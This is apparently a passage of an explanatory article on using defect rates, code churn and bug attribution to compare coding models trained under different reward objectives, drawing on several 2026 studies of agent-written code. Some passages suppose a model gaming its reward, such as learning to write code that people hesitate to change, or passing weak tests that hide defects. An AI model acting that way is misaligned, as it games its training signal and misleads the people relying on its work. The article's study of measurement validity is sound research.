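# Defect rates, code churn and bug attribution as outcome measures for comparing coding models trained under different objectives

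## What is being compared, and what would make a measure valid

A coding model is a large language model that writes and edits software. Developers usually train it in stages. It first learns to predict text, much of it program code. In a later stage, often reinforcement learning, the model attempts programming tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training objective is what the developers choose to reward. Some reward code that passes tests, while others reward code that a judge approves of or that users keep.

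Two models trained from the same base under different objectives will write different code, and it is not obvious how to tell which writes it better. One approach is to measure what happens to the code after delivery. Engineers can count defects, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. They can measure code churn, the amount of code that people change or delete within a stated time after it was written. Or they can use bug attribution, which traces each bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug. Each of these is an outcome measure, a quantity recorded after delivery and used to judge the model that wrote the code. Engineers devised all three before coding models existed, to study human programmers and their projects, and comparing training objectives is a more demanding use.

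### The life of a change

Most projects keep their code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change to them. A programmer, or a coding model working for one, proposes changes by opening a pull request, which contains the changes and a description. Reviewers comment and ask for revisions. If they are satisfied, someone merges the changes into the project's main code. Maintenance follows, and is often the longest stage. People run the code, report faults in it, adapt it to new requirements, tidy it, and sometimes throw it away.

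The outcome measures use data from the weeks or months after the merge. A training reward typically arrives within minutes or hours of the attempt, before anyone has had to maintain the code.

Old pull requests also supply much of the training material. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's language-model group, the Qwen Team, describes an automated pipeline that splits a merged pull request into the repair and its tests, then restores the repository to its state before the repair. The model must then produce its own repair. The pipeline accepts the tests as a grader only if they fail on the faulty code and pass once the human repair is in place. The resulting pass/fail exercise omits some of what people cared about when they discussed, reviewed and accepted the change. The Qwen Team points out that the real intent behind a change may rest on offline discussions, project conventions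 or maintainers' expectations, which the extracted task description captures only in part.

### Four sources of reward

Executable tests are the main source of reward for training coding models. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call a reward for passing every test a standard recipe for training software agents. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the same all-or-nothing reward, in which a response earns 1 if it passes the validation checks and 0 if it does not. Tests are easy to run in bulk, but they cover only what their authors thought to check. When a wrong solution passes (a false positive), the model is rewarded for a mistake, and when a right solution fails (a false negative), it is penalized for correct work. Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed helps less than it appears to because, as Xu and colleagues observe,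 a function may have one hard test or a hundred trivial ones.

Some work has no natural pass or fail. A web page, for example, can load without errors and still look terrible. For such tasks the Qwen Team uses a second language model as a judge, which scores the page against a written checklist averaging 25.9 items and covering matters such as function, content and layout. The team compared this judge with human annotators on 671 tasks and eight models. The judge's ranking of the models was close to the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but when two pages were compared directly, its verdicts matched the human ones only 34% to 41% of the time. A measure can therefore be adequate for ranking models, which is the purpose here, even if it is poor at judging any one piece of code.

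*The Verification Horizon* calls user feedback the most faithful source, since the intent is the user's own. The team collected 125,528 working sessions between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies. Replies such as "No, revert it" were labeled as rejection, while accepting the result and moving on to a new requirement counted as implicit approval. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team then trained a model toward the stretches of work that drew approval and away from those that drew rejection. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repository problems graded by tests, this model solved 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on the same sessions without the labels.

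The remaining source is an agent that evaluates code for tasks such as building a whole project from a written specification. It breaks the specification into a checklist, runs the code, and gives a score. To check whether the scores were valid, the team compared them with results from the original projects' test suites. The best agent picked the candidate with the highest test score 70.4% of the time, from at most four candidates per task.

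Other rewards include similarity to a reference solution and written criteria applied without running the code, both mentioned in *CodeMidas* (2026), and developers often combine several signals. The Qwen Team's position that each reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, holds for all of them. Tests also often return in the final evaluation. For example, the team trained one model on what users thought of its work, then reported its success largely in tests passed.

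### Models A and B

As a running example, suppose models A and B share a base model. A's developers reward it for passing tests, while B's developers reward it when users keep its edits, for example when an edit is still in the file at the end of the working session. We want to know which model writes better code.

Suppose an online shop displays the wrong delivery date for orders placed after midnight, and a programmer asks two models for a fix. Model A adds a special case to the page that displays the date. Model B rewrites the shared function that calculates dates. Both fixes pass the tests, and reviewers would merge either. Three months later, a customer reports the same wrong date in a confirmation email, which A's special case didn't cover. This incident favors B, but B's rewrite may have broken another part of the shop that uses the shared function without anyone noticing yet. Because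 one incident is weak evidence, people use rates and totals over thousands of changes.

### A real comparison

The closest real counterpart is a comparison from the electronics company Xiaomi. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a 310-billion-parameter model, from the same starting point. One version learned from tests alone, like model A. The other, trained with a method named Gagar, learned from tests and a ranking of solution quality. This extra signal comes from an AI grader, whereas model B's would come from users, but the comparison has the same structure.

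In both versions, the model makes sixteen attempts at each task. An attempt's reward is 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Its advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. For example, if three attempts in a smaller group of six pass, the average reward is 0.5, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.5, whether its repair is clean or clumsy, and each failing attempt gets −0.5.

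Gagar alters the shares of the passing attempts. The grader, a language model that can open files and run checks, inspects all the attempts side by side and scores the passing ones from 1 to 5 on five weighted criteria: suitability of the approach (0.30), precision (0.25), minimality of the changes (0.20), avoidance of side effects (0.15) and consistency with the existing code (0.10). From the scores and the resulting ranking each passing attempt receives a factor *f*, at most 1. The new advantage is

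new advantage = old advantage × *f* ÷ (average *f* among the passing attempts).

With factors of 1, 0.85 and 0.4, the three passing attempts in the small case get 0.67, 0.57 and 0.27 instead of 0.5 each. Their total is still 1.5, and the failures stay at −0.5.

Keeping the total fixed mattered a good deal. A run that applied the same quality factors without restoring the total solved 56.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, after 28 training steps. The full method solved 62.2%. Both runs favoured the same kind of code, so a gap between two models can come from how the update is calculated as well as from what their developers chose to reward.

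The tests-only version's DeepSWE score fell from 58.5% at step 20 to 50.2% at step 28, when the team stopped it, while Gagar went on to peak at 63.4%. At step 28, Gagar used 111.6 turns per task and the tests-only version used 132.3. To assess quality beyond the tests, the team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 review attempts at 30 randomly chosen DeepSWE tasks without being told which version produced them. The average quality score was 4.03 for Gagar and 3.70 for the tests-only version. Among passing solutions only, Gagar's had an average win rate of 69.8%.

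These differences are real, but it is less clear what they represent. The quality scores come from the last checkpoint the two versions had in common, when the baseline was already deteriorating. More importantly, the reviewing model applied the same five criteria as the training grader. It was a different model from that grader, although the team had used Claude Opus 5 as the grader in an early implementation. Gagar's better scores show that training improved its performance on these criteria, but not whether maintainers would prefer its code. The stated aim is merge-ready code that needs less review and rework, but Dong and colleagues report no data on human review, merges, later defects or churn.

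Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, ran a broader comparison but used a narrower outcome, again judging the finished code only by whether it passed tests. Using matched settings, they trained four small coding models under each of five rewards: correct output format, valid syntax, a clean report from a static checker (a program that examines code without running it), similarity to a reference, and passing tests. The best reward depended on the model. On the HumanEval benchmark, the test reward raised Qwen2.5-Coder from 88.4% to 91.5% but lowered Dream-Coder from 70.1% to 68.3%, while the static-checker reward raised Dream-Coder to 73.8%. An answer about A and B may therefore hold only for the base model they share.

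### Four questions about a measure

Later outcomes seem to provide the missing evidence. Suppose a company lets its programmers use both models, A and B, and finds after six months that people have rewritten 12% of the lines from A and 8% of the lines from B. We would need to answer four separate questions before concluding that B writes better code.

1. Does the measure track quality?
2. Does the outcome belong to the model that gets the credit or blame for it?
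3. Did the model cause the difference?
4. Does the measure still track quality once developers have trained a model on it?

Whether the measure tracks quality is a question of construct validity. A construct is a concept that can't be measured directly, so researchers represent it with indicators. *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (2023) says that construct validity in software engineering depends on how adequately the concept is defined and how well the indicators represent it. The idea comes from psychology, where questionnaires are used to measure things like personality, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Code quality is a composite construct, since code can be good in one respect and bad in another. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, notes that ISO/IEC 25010, the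 international standard for software quality, lists nine characteristics, including security, maintainability and performance efficiency.

*Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (Arif, Kuutila and Ralph, 2026) lists the usual tests of construct validity, which can be applied to the 12% and the 8%. Rewriting has face validity if it looks like a sensible sign of bad code. It has content validity if it covers the relevant parts of quality, but a security hole that nobody has found causes no rewriting. Convergent validity requires agreement with measures that ought to agree, so heavily rewritten code should also have more defects. Discriminant validity requires that the measure not reflect things it isn't supposed to capture, such as how busy a project is. Predictive validity requires the measure to forecast what it should in theory, such as the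 cost of the next change.

Familiar metrics can fail such checks. Arif and colleagues analysed common measures of Java code, first in one large project and then in 22 others. Twenty-four of the measures fell into recognisable groups such as size and cohesion. Ten corresponded to no known dimension of quality, and ten more were too weakly related to the dimension they were supposed to measure. Lines of code per day is a cruder measure that also failed. *Defining Productivity*, a teaching text on research into programmers, describes how Apple used it in the early 1980s, and how the programmer Bill Atkinson once reported −2,000 after replacing 2,000 lines with a shorter and faster algorithm. A churn count would record this change as 2,000 lines of discarded code, whether the old code was bad or merely improvable.

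*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes predictive validity for AI evaluations as the ability of a score to forecast performance in deployment. Defects and churn pose a further difficulty because they are records of deployment, so researchers would normally check a benchmark against them. When the validity of these records is in doubt, they have to be checked against something else. The candidates are expert review and the measured cost of further work, and both are expensive.

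Credit and blame are hard to assign because code rarely has a single author. A programmer may accept an edit from model A, change half of it, and commit the result with their own work. If someone later rewrites those lines, the rewrite may reflect a failure by A, by the programmer, or by no one. The e-mail bug in the shop is also hard to attribute because the fault existed before A made its repair.

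Even if every line were reliably labelled with the model that wrote it, a difference in outcomes might not be caused by the models. Programmers might use A for experimental work that they expect to replace, and B for settled parts of the system. A's code would then be rewritten more often, however good it was. Statisticians call this confounding, where something that affects which model people use also affects the outcome. Laboratory comparisons avoid both the attribution problem and confounding. In the Gagar study, each version worked alone on the same tasks, so it is clear which version wrote which code, and no programmer chose which version got the easy work. The study does not establish whether its scores track quality as maintainers experience it. Field data on defects and churn are closer to what people care about, but they are much weaker evidence of which model wrote the code and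 whether the model caused the outcome.

Finally, a measure that tracks quality well among models that have never trained on it may stop doing so among models that have. In a small demonstration, Kadam trained two open models with reinforcement learning, rewarding solutions that passed tests and triggered no warnings from automatic code analysers. He compared them with the original models, drawing four samples from each model and keeping the best-ranked one. The trained models produced 6.3 and 6.7 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines, by a count that relied partly on the same analysers. He also compared the models on complexity, an AI judge's scores and two sets of security tests, none of which were part of the reward. Seven of these eight comparisons showed no difference beyond statistical uncertainty. Most published work could not have detected this, because only 70 of the 628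 studies in Kadam's accompanying review measured any aspect of quality other than the one they set out to improve.

The share of lines that people leave unchanged is a held-out measure for A, because it played no part in A's training, but it is close to the reward B was trained on. B could have produced the 8% by learning to write better code, or by learning to write code that people are reluctant to change, perhaps because it looks finished or is hard to follow.

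## Defect rates: which defects are counted, and per unit of what

Defect counts seem to compare A and B more directly than counts of rewritten lines, because people rewrite lines for good reasons as well as bad ones. Nobody can count all the defects in a program of any size, though, because some go unnoticed, so engineers count repairs instead. A defect leads to a repair only if somebody notices it, reports it, and finds a programmer who thinks it worth fixing. In the online shop, the wrong date in the confirmation e-mail went unreported for three months, and it might still be there if it had affected only a few customers a year.

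The defects people repair are also not a random sample of those that exist. *PROBE* (2026) compares bugs that people had fixed in 20 open-source Python and TypeScript/JavaScript repositories with bugs that coding agents found. Its main finding is that agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. Part of this difference may come from which bugs agents are good at spotting. Even so, a project's repair history is a doubtful guide to the defects in its code.

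### From a defect to a recorded fix

The number of fixes that a company sees is the product of four quantities:

recorded fixes = changes × true defects per change × chance that someone detects a defect within the window × chance that someone records the repair as a fix

The window is the period during which the company watches each change for defects, often 30 or 90 days. Suppose models A and B each make 1,000 changes and introduce 10 defects. A's defects usually crash the program, and people find 80% of them within 90 days. B's defects are silent, such as a total rounded the wrong way, and people find only 40% in that time. If programmers record every repair, A's measured rate is 8 per 1,000 changes and B's is 4. A looks twice as bad, although both models introduced the same number of defects. A shop owner might well prefer A's defects, because a silent one can put wrong totals on invoices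 for months before anyone notices.

B could introduce 20 defects per 1,000 changes and still only tie with A on the measured rate. A longer window helps, because people eventually find many of the silent defects. If each model introduced 10 defects per 1,000 changes, and people found 95% of A's and 80% of B's within two years, the measured rates would be 9.5 and 8. But both models would probably be obsolete by then.

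The comparison requires the product of the last two quantities to be about the same for both models, but people don't have to find most of the defects. If they found 30% of A's and 30% of B's, the rates would be 3 and 3, which is still the right comparison, only from less data. Different training objectives give a reason to doubt that the product is the same. Training on tests removes defects that tests catch, so the remaining ones are more likely to be the kind that tests miss. B gets its reward when the working session ends, so it loses the reward for a fault that the user sees during the session but not for one that surfaces a month later. Either objective could reduce the true number of defects or make the remaining ones harder to find, and the count of fixes would fall in both cases.

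### Per line, change, task or hour

A count of fixes also needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can reverse the ranking. Suppose models A and B complete the same 1,000 tasks and people record 10 fixes for each. B writes longer code, splits each task into two pull requests, and happens to work on features that customers use less.

| Denominator | A's total | B's total | A's fixes per 1,000 | B's fixes per 1,000 |
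|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Lines added | 20,000 | 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hours of use | 50,000 | 25,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Defects per line is the easiest rate to compute and the easiest to lower without improving anything. If model A does a job in 20 lines and model B takes 50, with the same number of defects, B's rate is less than half of A's, even though B's code gives the next programmer more to read. The rate per change depends on how finely a model divides its work. The rate per hour of use partly accounts for detection, since people have fewer chances to find a fault in code that seldom runs, but most repositories don't record hours of use. For comparing training objectives, the rate per task is the best of these four, provided that both models get the same tasks.

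*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used SonarQube, a program that checks code against a set of rules, to find the problems that five coding agents had added in 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests. The agents differed in the raw number of new problems, but the differences largely disappeared after division by the number of lines changed. The paper attributes this to some agents opening larger pull requests. Dividing by size is fair if the agents did more work in the larger pull requests. If an agent wrote 200 lines where 80 would have done, the division hides any extra problems introduced by the unnecessary lines.

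*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) shows that comparisons between coding agents and human programmers depend on the measure used. The agents studied all added about as much defect-prone code as humans, with differences between −0.03 and 0.05 on a scale where 0 means none. The share of pull requests with at least one security smell (a pattern that often goes with a vulnerability) varied more, from 1.6% for Cursor and 2.5% for Codex to 9.5% for Claude Code, which was about twice the human rate. Yet projects reverted 10.5% of Claude Code's pull requests within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of human ones. The estimate is rough because the study had only 267 pull requests from Claude Code, but revert rates alone would not have revealed the extra security smells.

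### How a change comes to count as a fix

Researchers usually find repairs in one of two ways, both of which produce many errors. They look for changes linked to a report labelled as a bug in the project's issue tracker, or they search for words such as "fix" and "error" in the messages that programmers attach to their commits (saved sets of changes).

In 2013, Herzig and colleagues checked 7,401 reports from five projects by hand. One in three reports labelled as defects did not describe one, so 39% of files were wrongly counted as defective, according to *On the feasibility of automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (2020). *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) repeated the check on 11,295 bug reports linked to commits and found a median of 42.3% mislabelled. Bugs filed under other labels seem much rarer. The same paper estimates from Herzig's data that only 0.4% to 3.5% of reports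 with other labels are bugs.

Identifying bug fixes by keyword is about as unreliable. *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019) re-examined a well-known study that had compared programming languages by their bug-fixing commits. Developers reviewed 400 of the commits and judged that 36% of those labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes, while 11% of those not labelled as bug fixes were. One false match came from the word "infix", a term for operators such as the plus sign, and another from "formatting fixes" that turned tabs into spaces. *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019) lists all 71 false positives among the 197 commits labelled as bug fixes, including one that fixed comments and added a helper function. It disagrees with the developers about six of the 71, so people don't always agree on what a bug fix is either. Once the reanalysis allowed for the labelling errors and for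 differences between projects, the number of languages associated with defects fell from 11 to 4.

False labels that affect both models equally make the relative difference between them look smaller, but don't create a difference where none exists. If three false fixes per 1,000 changes are added to each model's count, the rates of 8 and 4 become 11 and 7, and A's rate looks 57% higher than B's instead of twice as high. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021) notes that, according to some later studies, mislabelling may not badly harm programs that predict bugs, because the errors may not be random. In a comparison of two models, however, non-random errors are the main concern because they can affect one model more than the other.

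Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, describe a keyword rule from their earlier work that treated "auth", short for authentication, as a sign of preventive maintenance. When the rule matched parts of words, it also picked up "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commit messages. Largely because of this, the preventive share of later changes came out at 29.7% for agents' code and 18.8% for human code.

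Rahman and colleagues then tested keyword rules against language models. They used 618 commits that a person had sorted into four kinds: corrective (fixing a defect), perfective (improving what exists), adaptive (adding or adapting functions) and preventive. They measured agreement with that person's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Keyword rules scored 0.38. Three language models, alone or in combination, scored 0.69 to 0.72. A second person also labeled 100 of the commits and agreed with the first at 0.68, so the models matched the first person's labels about as well as another person did.

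The keyword rules mostly erred by calling too many commits corrective. In the full set of 5,303 commits, they called 584 corrective that all three language models agreed were adaptive or agreed were perfective, compared with 57 errors in the other direction. One commit that the rules called corrective had a message beginning "fix:", but it restyled 128 lines written by the agent Devin so that an automatic check would pass. Language models also make errors, and they tend to make the same ones as each other. When all three agreed, their label matched the human one 86% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 54% of the time, so a person should read those commits.

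### Xia and Miller: corrections to agents' code

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, applied this kind of measurement to code from agents and from people. They chose 182 open-source repositories where both were regularly active and collected the commits merged between May 2025 and May 2026. They identified agents' commits from author names, e-mail addresses and signatures.

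Xia and Miller then tracked every added line with a program that replayed the later changes in order, followed each line as it moved, and recorded the first commit that altered or deleted it. They checked the results in a second pass with git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line. To decide why a line had been altered or deleted, they sorted the later commits by file type, message prefix and keywords, and gave unclear cases to a language model. On a sample of 100 commits, the sorting agreed with one author's labels at a kappa of 0.94.

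The main results are hazard ratios, which compare how likely agents' lines and human lines are to change at any given moment. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Xia and Miller stratified their models by repository, to compare agents' lines only with human lines in the same project, and adjusted for file type. For changes of every kind the ratio was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so the data are consistent with no difference. For corrective changes it was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12), and for ordinary bug fixes 1.51 (1.06 to 2.16). The ratios for security fixes and reverts were also above 1, but were too uncertain to support a conclusion. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

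Agents' lines received more bug fixes but fewer changes for formatting, releases and build settings. These differences roughly cancelled out, so a total count of changes would not have shown the difference in bug fixes. Using the later history of code as evidence about defects therefore depends on the labels that record what each change was for.

Counting defects by the existing lines that repairs remove or change can skew comparisons between models. A repair that deletes a 300-line function adds 300 to the count, while a repair that inserts a missing check between two existing lines adds nothing. A model that tends to write wrong code will therefore look worse than one that tends to leave things out, even when their defects are equally numerous and serious.

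Xia and Miller also ran two scanners on the files before and after each commit, so they didn't have to wait for people to find defects. Semgrep looks for security weaknesses in source code, and OSV-Scanner looks for known vulnerabilities in the outside packages a project depends on. Per changed line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many Semgrep findings as people, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. For dependencies, the corresponding ratios were 1.10 and 1.15. A scanner applies the same rules to all code as soon as it arrives, so whether a defect is loud or silent doesn't affect whether it is counted, at least for the kinds of defect the rules cover. But scanners also raise false alarms, and a weakness they flag may never cause harm.

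In a separate analysis by month, a rise of ten percentage points in the agents' share of a project's code was associated with about 8% higher odds that a commit in the following month was corrective. Agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines, and people made the rest.

The human group includes some AI-written code, because people paste in code from chatbots and accept suggestions in their editors without leaving a trace in the commit. Xia and Miller expect this to make the two groups look more alike than they are. Labels near the border between a fix and an improvement may be wrong. The study covers only active open-source projects over thirteen months, and it pools all the agents.

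Xia and Miller's result for corrective changes is less secure than its confidence interval suggests. Rahman and colleagues repeated the design on their own data from 215 repositories and also found no significant overall difference between agents' and human code. For corrective changes, keyword-first labels gave a hazard ratio of 0.68, meaning that agents' code needed less correction than human code, while labels from language models gave 1.37, meaning more. Neither figure was statistically significant. The choice of labelling method can therefore reverse the direction of the estimate, even in a design that was careful in nearly every other respect. This does not prove that Xia and Miller's labels were wrong, because Rahman and colleagues used cruder keyword rules. After correcting the language models' labels for their known errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about one in four of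 the commits that later changed the code was corrective, for both agents' and human code.

### Takerngsaksiri: verified fixes within 30 days

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, defined a fix more carefully. They started from 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people, all in repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). For each one, they looked for a candidate fix, which was a later pull request of type "fix" that the same project merged within 30 days and that edited at least one of the same files. They ignored overlaps in frequently changed files, such as changelogs.

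Two authors then read 50 sampled pairs to judge whether the second pull request repaired something the first had introduced, and they agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the remaining pairs. In a further check, 54 of the 60 fixes it had confirmed were genuine.

Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of history, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one after checking. About four out of five apparent cases were something else, usually later work that happened to touch the same file. Measuring defects by counting later fixes to the same files would therefore mostly measure how often those files were changed.

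Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people only over the period that both datasets covered. In that period, 3.68% of the agents' pull requests and 2.34% of the human ones had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (1.10 to 2.39). Half of the month's fixes came in the first week.

The method misses repairs in other files, repairs after 30 days, and repairs that a programmer includes in a pull request of another type. It would have missed the shop's e-mail bug, because the customer complained after three months and the repair would probably not have touched the page that A edited. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat their rates as minimums. They argue that the comparison still holds because they applied the same rules to both groups. That is only partly convincing, because the same rules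 can miss different shares of the two groups' repairs, for instance if agents open a separate "fix" pull request for every slip while people correct their own during other work. The same agent that wrote the code made 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' code, so agents' habits affect the number of recorded fixes as well as the number of defects.

Rahman and colleagues read a small sample of 20 cases in which Devin had modified its own earlier code, and judged that 14 belonged to the original piece of work or to the next in a series of similar ones. A quick second pull request may be a sign of bad code, or just of an agent that works in small steps.

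The two studies use different units, data and ways of recognising a fix, yet both found that agents' code was corrected at roughly one and a half times the rate of human code. This agreement is some evidence of a real difference, but the confidence intervals extend down to 1.05 and 1.10, and the re-run with other labels shows that such a result can easily change. Agents' code in these projects probably needed somewhat more fixing, though the absolute difference was small, at about one pull request or one line in a hundred.

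### From agents and humans to A and B

All of this evidence compares agents with human programmers rather than one training objective with another, so a higher rate of fixes for agents gives no reason to prefer A to B. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report the share of pull requests with a verified fix for individual agents, from 3.2% for Claude Code to 5.5% for OpenAI's Codex. But these agents differ in their base models, tools, users and projects, as well as in what their developers rewarded, and the Claude Code figure is based on 63 pull requests.

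The studies give an idea of how much data a comparison of A and B would need. Verified fixes are rare, so by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a company would need about 2,500 merged pull requests from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 3.68% and 2.34%. Two versions of the same base model would probably differ by less. To tell 3.0% from 2.5%, the company would need about 17,000 from each, which only the makers of popular tools have. It would need even more in practice, because pull requests in one project tend to succeed or fail together.

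### What a bug count leaves out

Even a perfect count of bugs would cover only some of what programmers dislike about a model's code. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) collected complaints from commits that repaired code from an AI tool, conversations in which programmers pointed out a mistake to ChatGPT, and interviews with 20 people who use such tools. They sorted the complaints into 87 types of issue under eight headings. Functional correctness, the heading closest to the everyday meaning of a bug, accounts for 27 of these types and 38.8% of the cases. The other headings are build and compilation errors, configuration, maintainability and readability, testing, performance, documentation, and the user interface.

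Some defects cause trouble that nobody would report as a bug. In one conversation, a programmer complained that the model had written a second version of a component the project already had. Both versions may work until someone changes one and forgets the other. Maintainability came up in 95% of the interviews, and half of the interviewees mentioned duplicated code as a persistent problem. Duplicated code also adds lines, which lowers the defect rate per line.

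The defect count also depends on the source of the data. Tufano and colleagues found 54 cases of a fundamentally wrong algorithm in the conversations and only 7 in the commits, probably because programmers notice that kind of mistake before they commit the code. A defect count that starts at the merge leaves out mistakes that users have already spent time dealing with. If A makes many errors that its users catch at once, and B makes few, the two could still have the same defect rate after the merge.

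The commits were also hard to find. The team searched for commit messages that contained a word for repairing, a word for a problem, a phrase such as "caused by" and the name of an AI tool, all close together. Of the 914 matches, 485 were false positives, and only 230 were usable examples of a repair to AI-written code. For example, a message about fixing issues "reported by Copilot" may refer to Copilot as the reviewer rather than the author. The search also misses every repair whose author didn't mention an AI tool.

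Five of the 87 types are testing problems that emerged only in the interviews, including tests that cover too little and tests of situations that would never occur. Programmers seldom record a weak test as a bug, because it triggers no alert and doesn't change how the software runs. But weak tests make other defects less likely to be detected within the window, so a model that writes poor tests alongside its code can have a lower recorded defect rate because of them.

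## Code churn and survival: when rewriting code is a bad sign

Defect counts include only the defects somebody notices, whereas churn can be measured from a project's history, which records every changed line regardless of the reason for the change. Churn data are also plentiful, because programmers change a sizeable share of new lines within months, while only a few pull requests in a hundred lead to a verified fix. However, it is hard to know what a rewrite implies about the code it replaced.

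"Churn" can mean several different quantities. Suppose the shop's file for delivery dates has 100 lines just after a merge, including 20 that model A wrote in the merged pull request. On day 5 a programmer changes 3 of A's lines. On day 40 another programmer adds 12 lines, changes 7 lines that A did not write, and deletes 2 of A's lines. Nobody changes the file again before day 90, when it has 110 lines.

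| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute churn | 12 added + 10 changed + 2 deleted | 24 lines |
| Relative churn | 22 added or changed ÷ 110 in the file | 20% |
| Two-week churn of A's lines | 3 changed by day 14 ÷ 20 | 15% |
| Survival of A's lines at 90 days | 15 unmodified ÷ 20 | 75% |

Absolute and relative churn describe the file. They include new lines and don't distinguish old lines by author, so only 5 of the 24 lines of absolute churn involve A's code. Two-week churn and survival track particular lines from the day they enter the project, so they are the natural choice for judging a model.

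### Churn as a predictor of defects

Much of churn's reputation as a warning sign comes from a 2005 paper, *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*. In it, Nagappan and Ball studied the changes between Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack. The code came to about 45 million lines, compiled into 2,465 binaries. For each binary, they tried to predict the number of defects per thousand lines in the service pack.

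Absolute measures, such as the number of lines added or changed, explained only 5% of the variation in defect density, while eight relative measures explained 81%. The relative measures included the share of a binary's lines that programmers had added or changed, the share of its files they had touched, and the number of changes per touched file. Nagappan and Ball fitted a model using the relative measures to two thirds of the binaries and used it to predict defect density in the rest. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.93. They also used the relative measures to classify binaries as fault-prone or not, with 89% accuracy.

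Part of the contrast between 5% and 81% may arise because defect density and some of the relative measures are both divided by the size of the binary. The data also come from a single product. The bigger problem for comparing A and B is that Nagappan and Ball looked at defects after the changes. They found more of them in heavily changed components, but did not examine whether the lines that programmers replaced had been worse than the lines they left alone. They also pointed out that not all churn comes from fixing bugs, and used a high ratio of churned to deleted lines as a sign of new features.

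GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing programmers' work, later used churn to judge the effect of AI. In its report *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) counted a line as churned if someone reverted or substantially revised it within two weeks of the commit. They interpreted churned lines as work that was "either incomplete or erroneous" when committed. Among 153 million changed lines, churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023. The report's headline claim, that churn would double between 2021 and 2024, was a projection that Harding and Kloster got by having an OpenAI model fit a curve to the earlier years.

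GitClear's 2024 report "Coding on Copilot" had no data on which lines AI had written, so it assumed that the use of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot was zero in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. It reported a correlation of 0.98 between these figures and churn. With so few yearly figures, almost anything that grew over the same period would correlate strongly with churn.

GitClear has since measured AI use more directly. Its *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* compares 2,172 developer-weeks using records from the AI tools, where the providers allow it. The company's page *AI Research Background* lists a January 2026 finding that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, and 9 times as much churn. Their churn relative to durable code was therefore between 0.9 and 2.3 times that of non-users. GitClear attributes part of the gap in output to differences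 between the developers who use AI heavily and those who don't.

### Good code that people rewrite and bad code that they keep

Rewritten code is a sign of bad code only if people rewrote it because it was bad. Suppose the shop wants to know whether customers would pay for gift-wrapping, and B writes a rough version in an afternoon. The shop tries it for ten days, then a programmer deletes it and builds a proper one. B's code has a two-week churn of 100%, although it did what the shop wanted. If gift-wrapping proves popular, programmers will add messages and a choice of paper, changing many lines of the proper version too. Those lines might have stayed the same if customers had ignored the option.

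Bad code can also last. A discount routine that no page uses any more may keep its bug for a decade. Other code survives because it is so tangled that programmers are afraid to change it, so they work around it by adding lines in other files.

Counting only corrective changes helps with the prototype and the popular feature, but not with the dead routine or the tangled code, because code that people leave alone gets no corrections either.

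Large-scale data suggest that such cases are common. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) followed 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects. Of the 11.0 million lines that were permanently removed, 45% went when someone deleted the whole file, and another 19% in commits that deleted more than a hundred lines of a file. Most deletions therefore reflect a decision about a feature or module and are weak evidence about the individual line. Gurov also examined habits that programmers consider bad practice. People were quicker to revise lines that suppressed compiler errors, but slower to revise lines that contained hard-coded web addresses. Including these habits barely improved predictions that already accounted for the circumstances in which a line was written.

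### How survival analysis works

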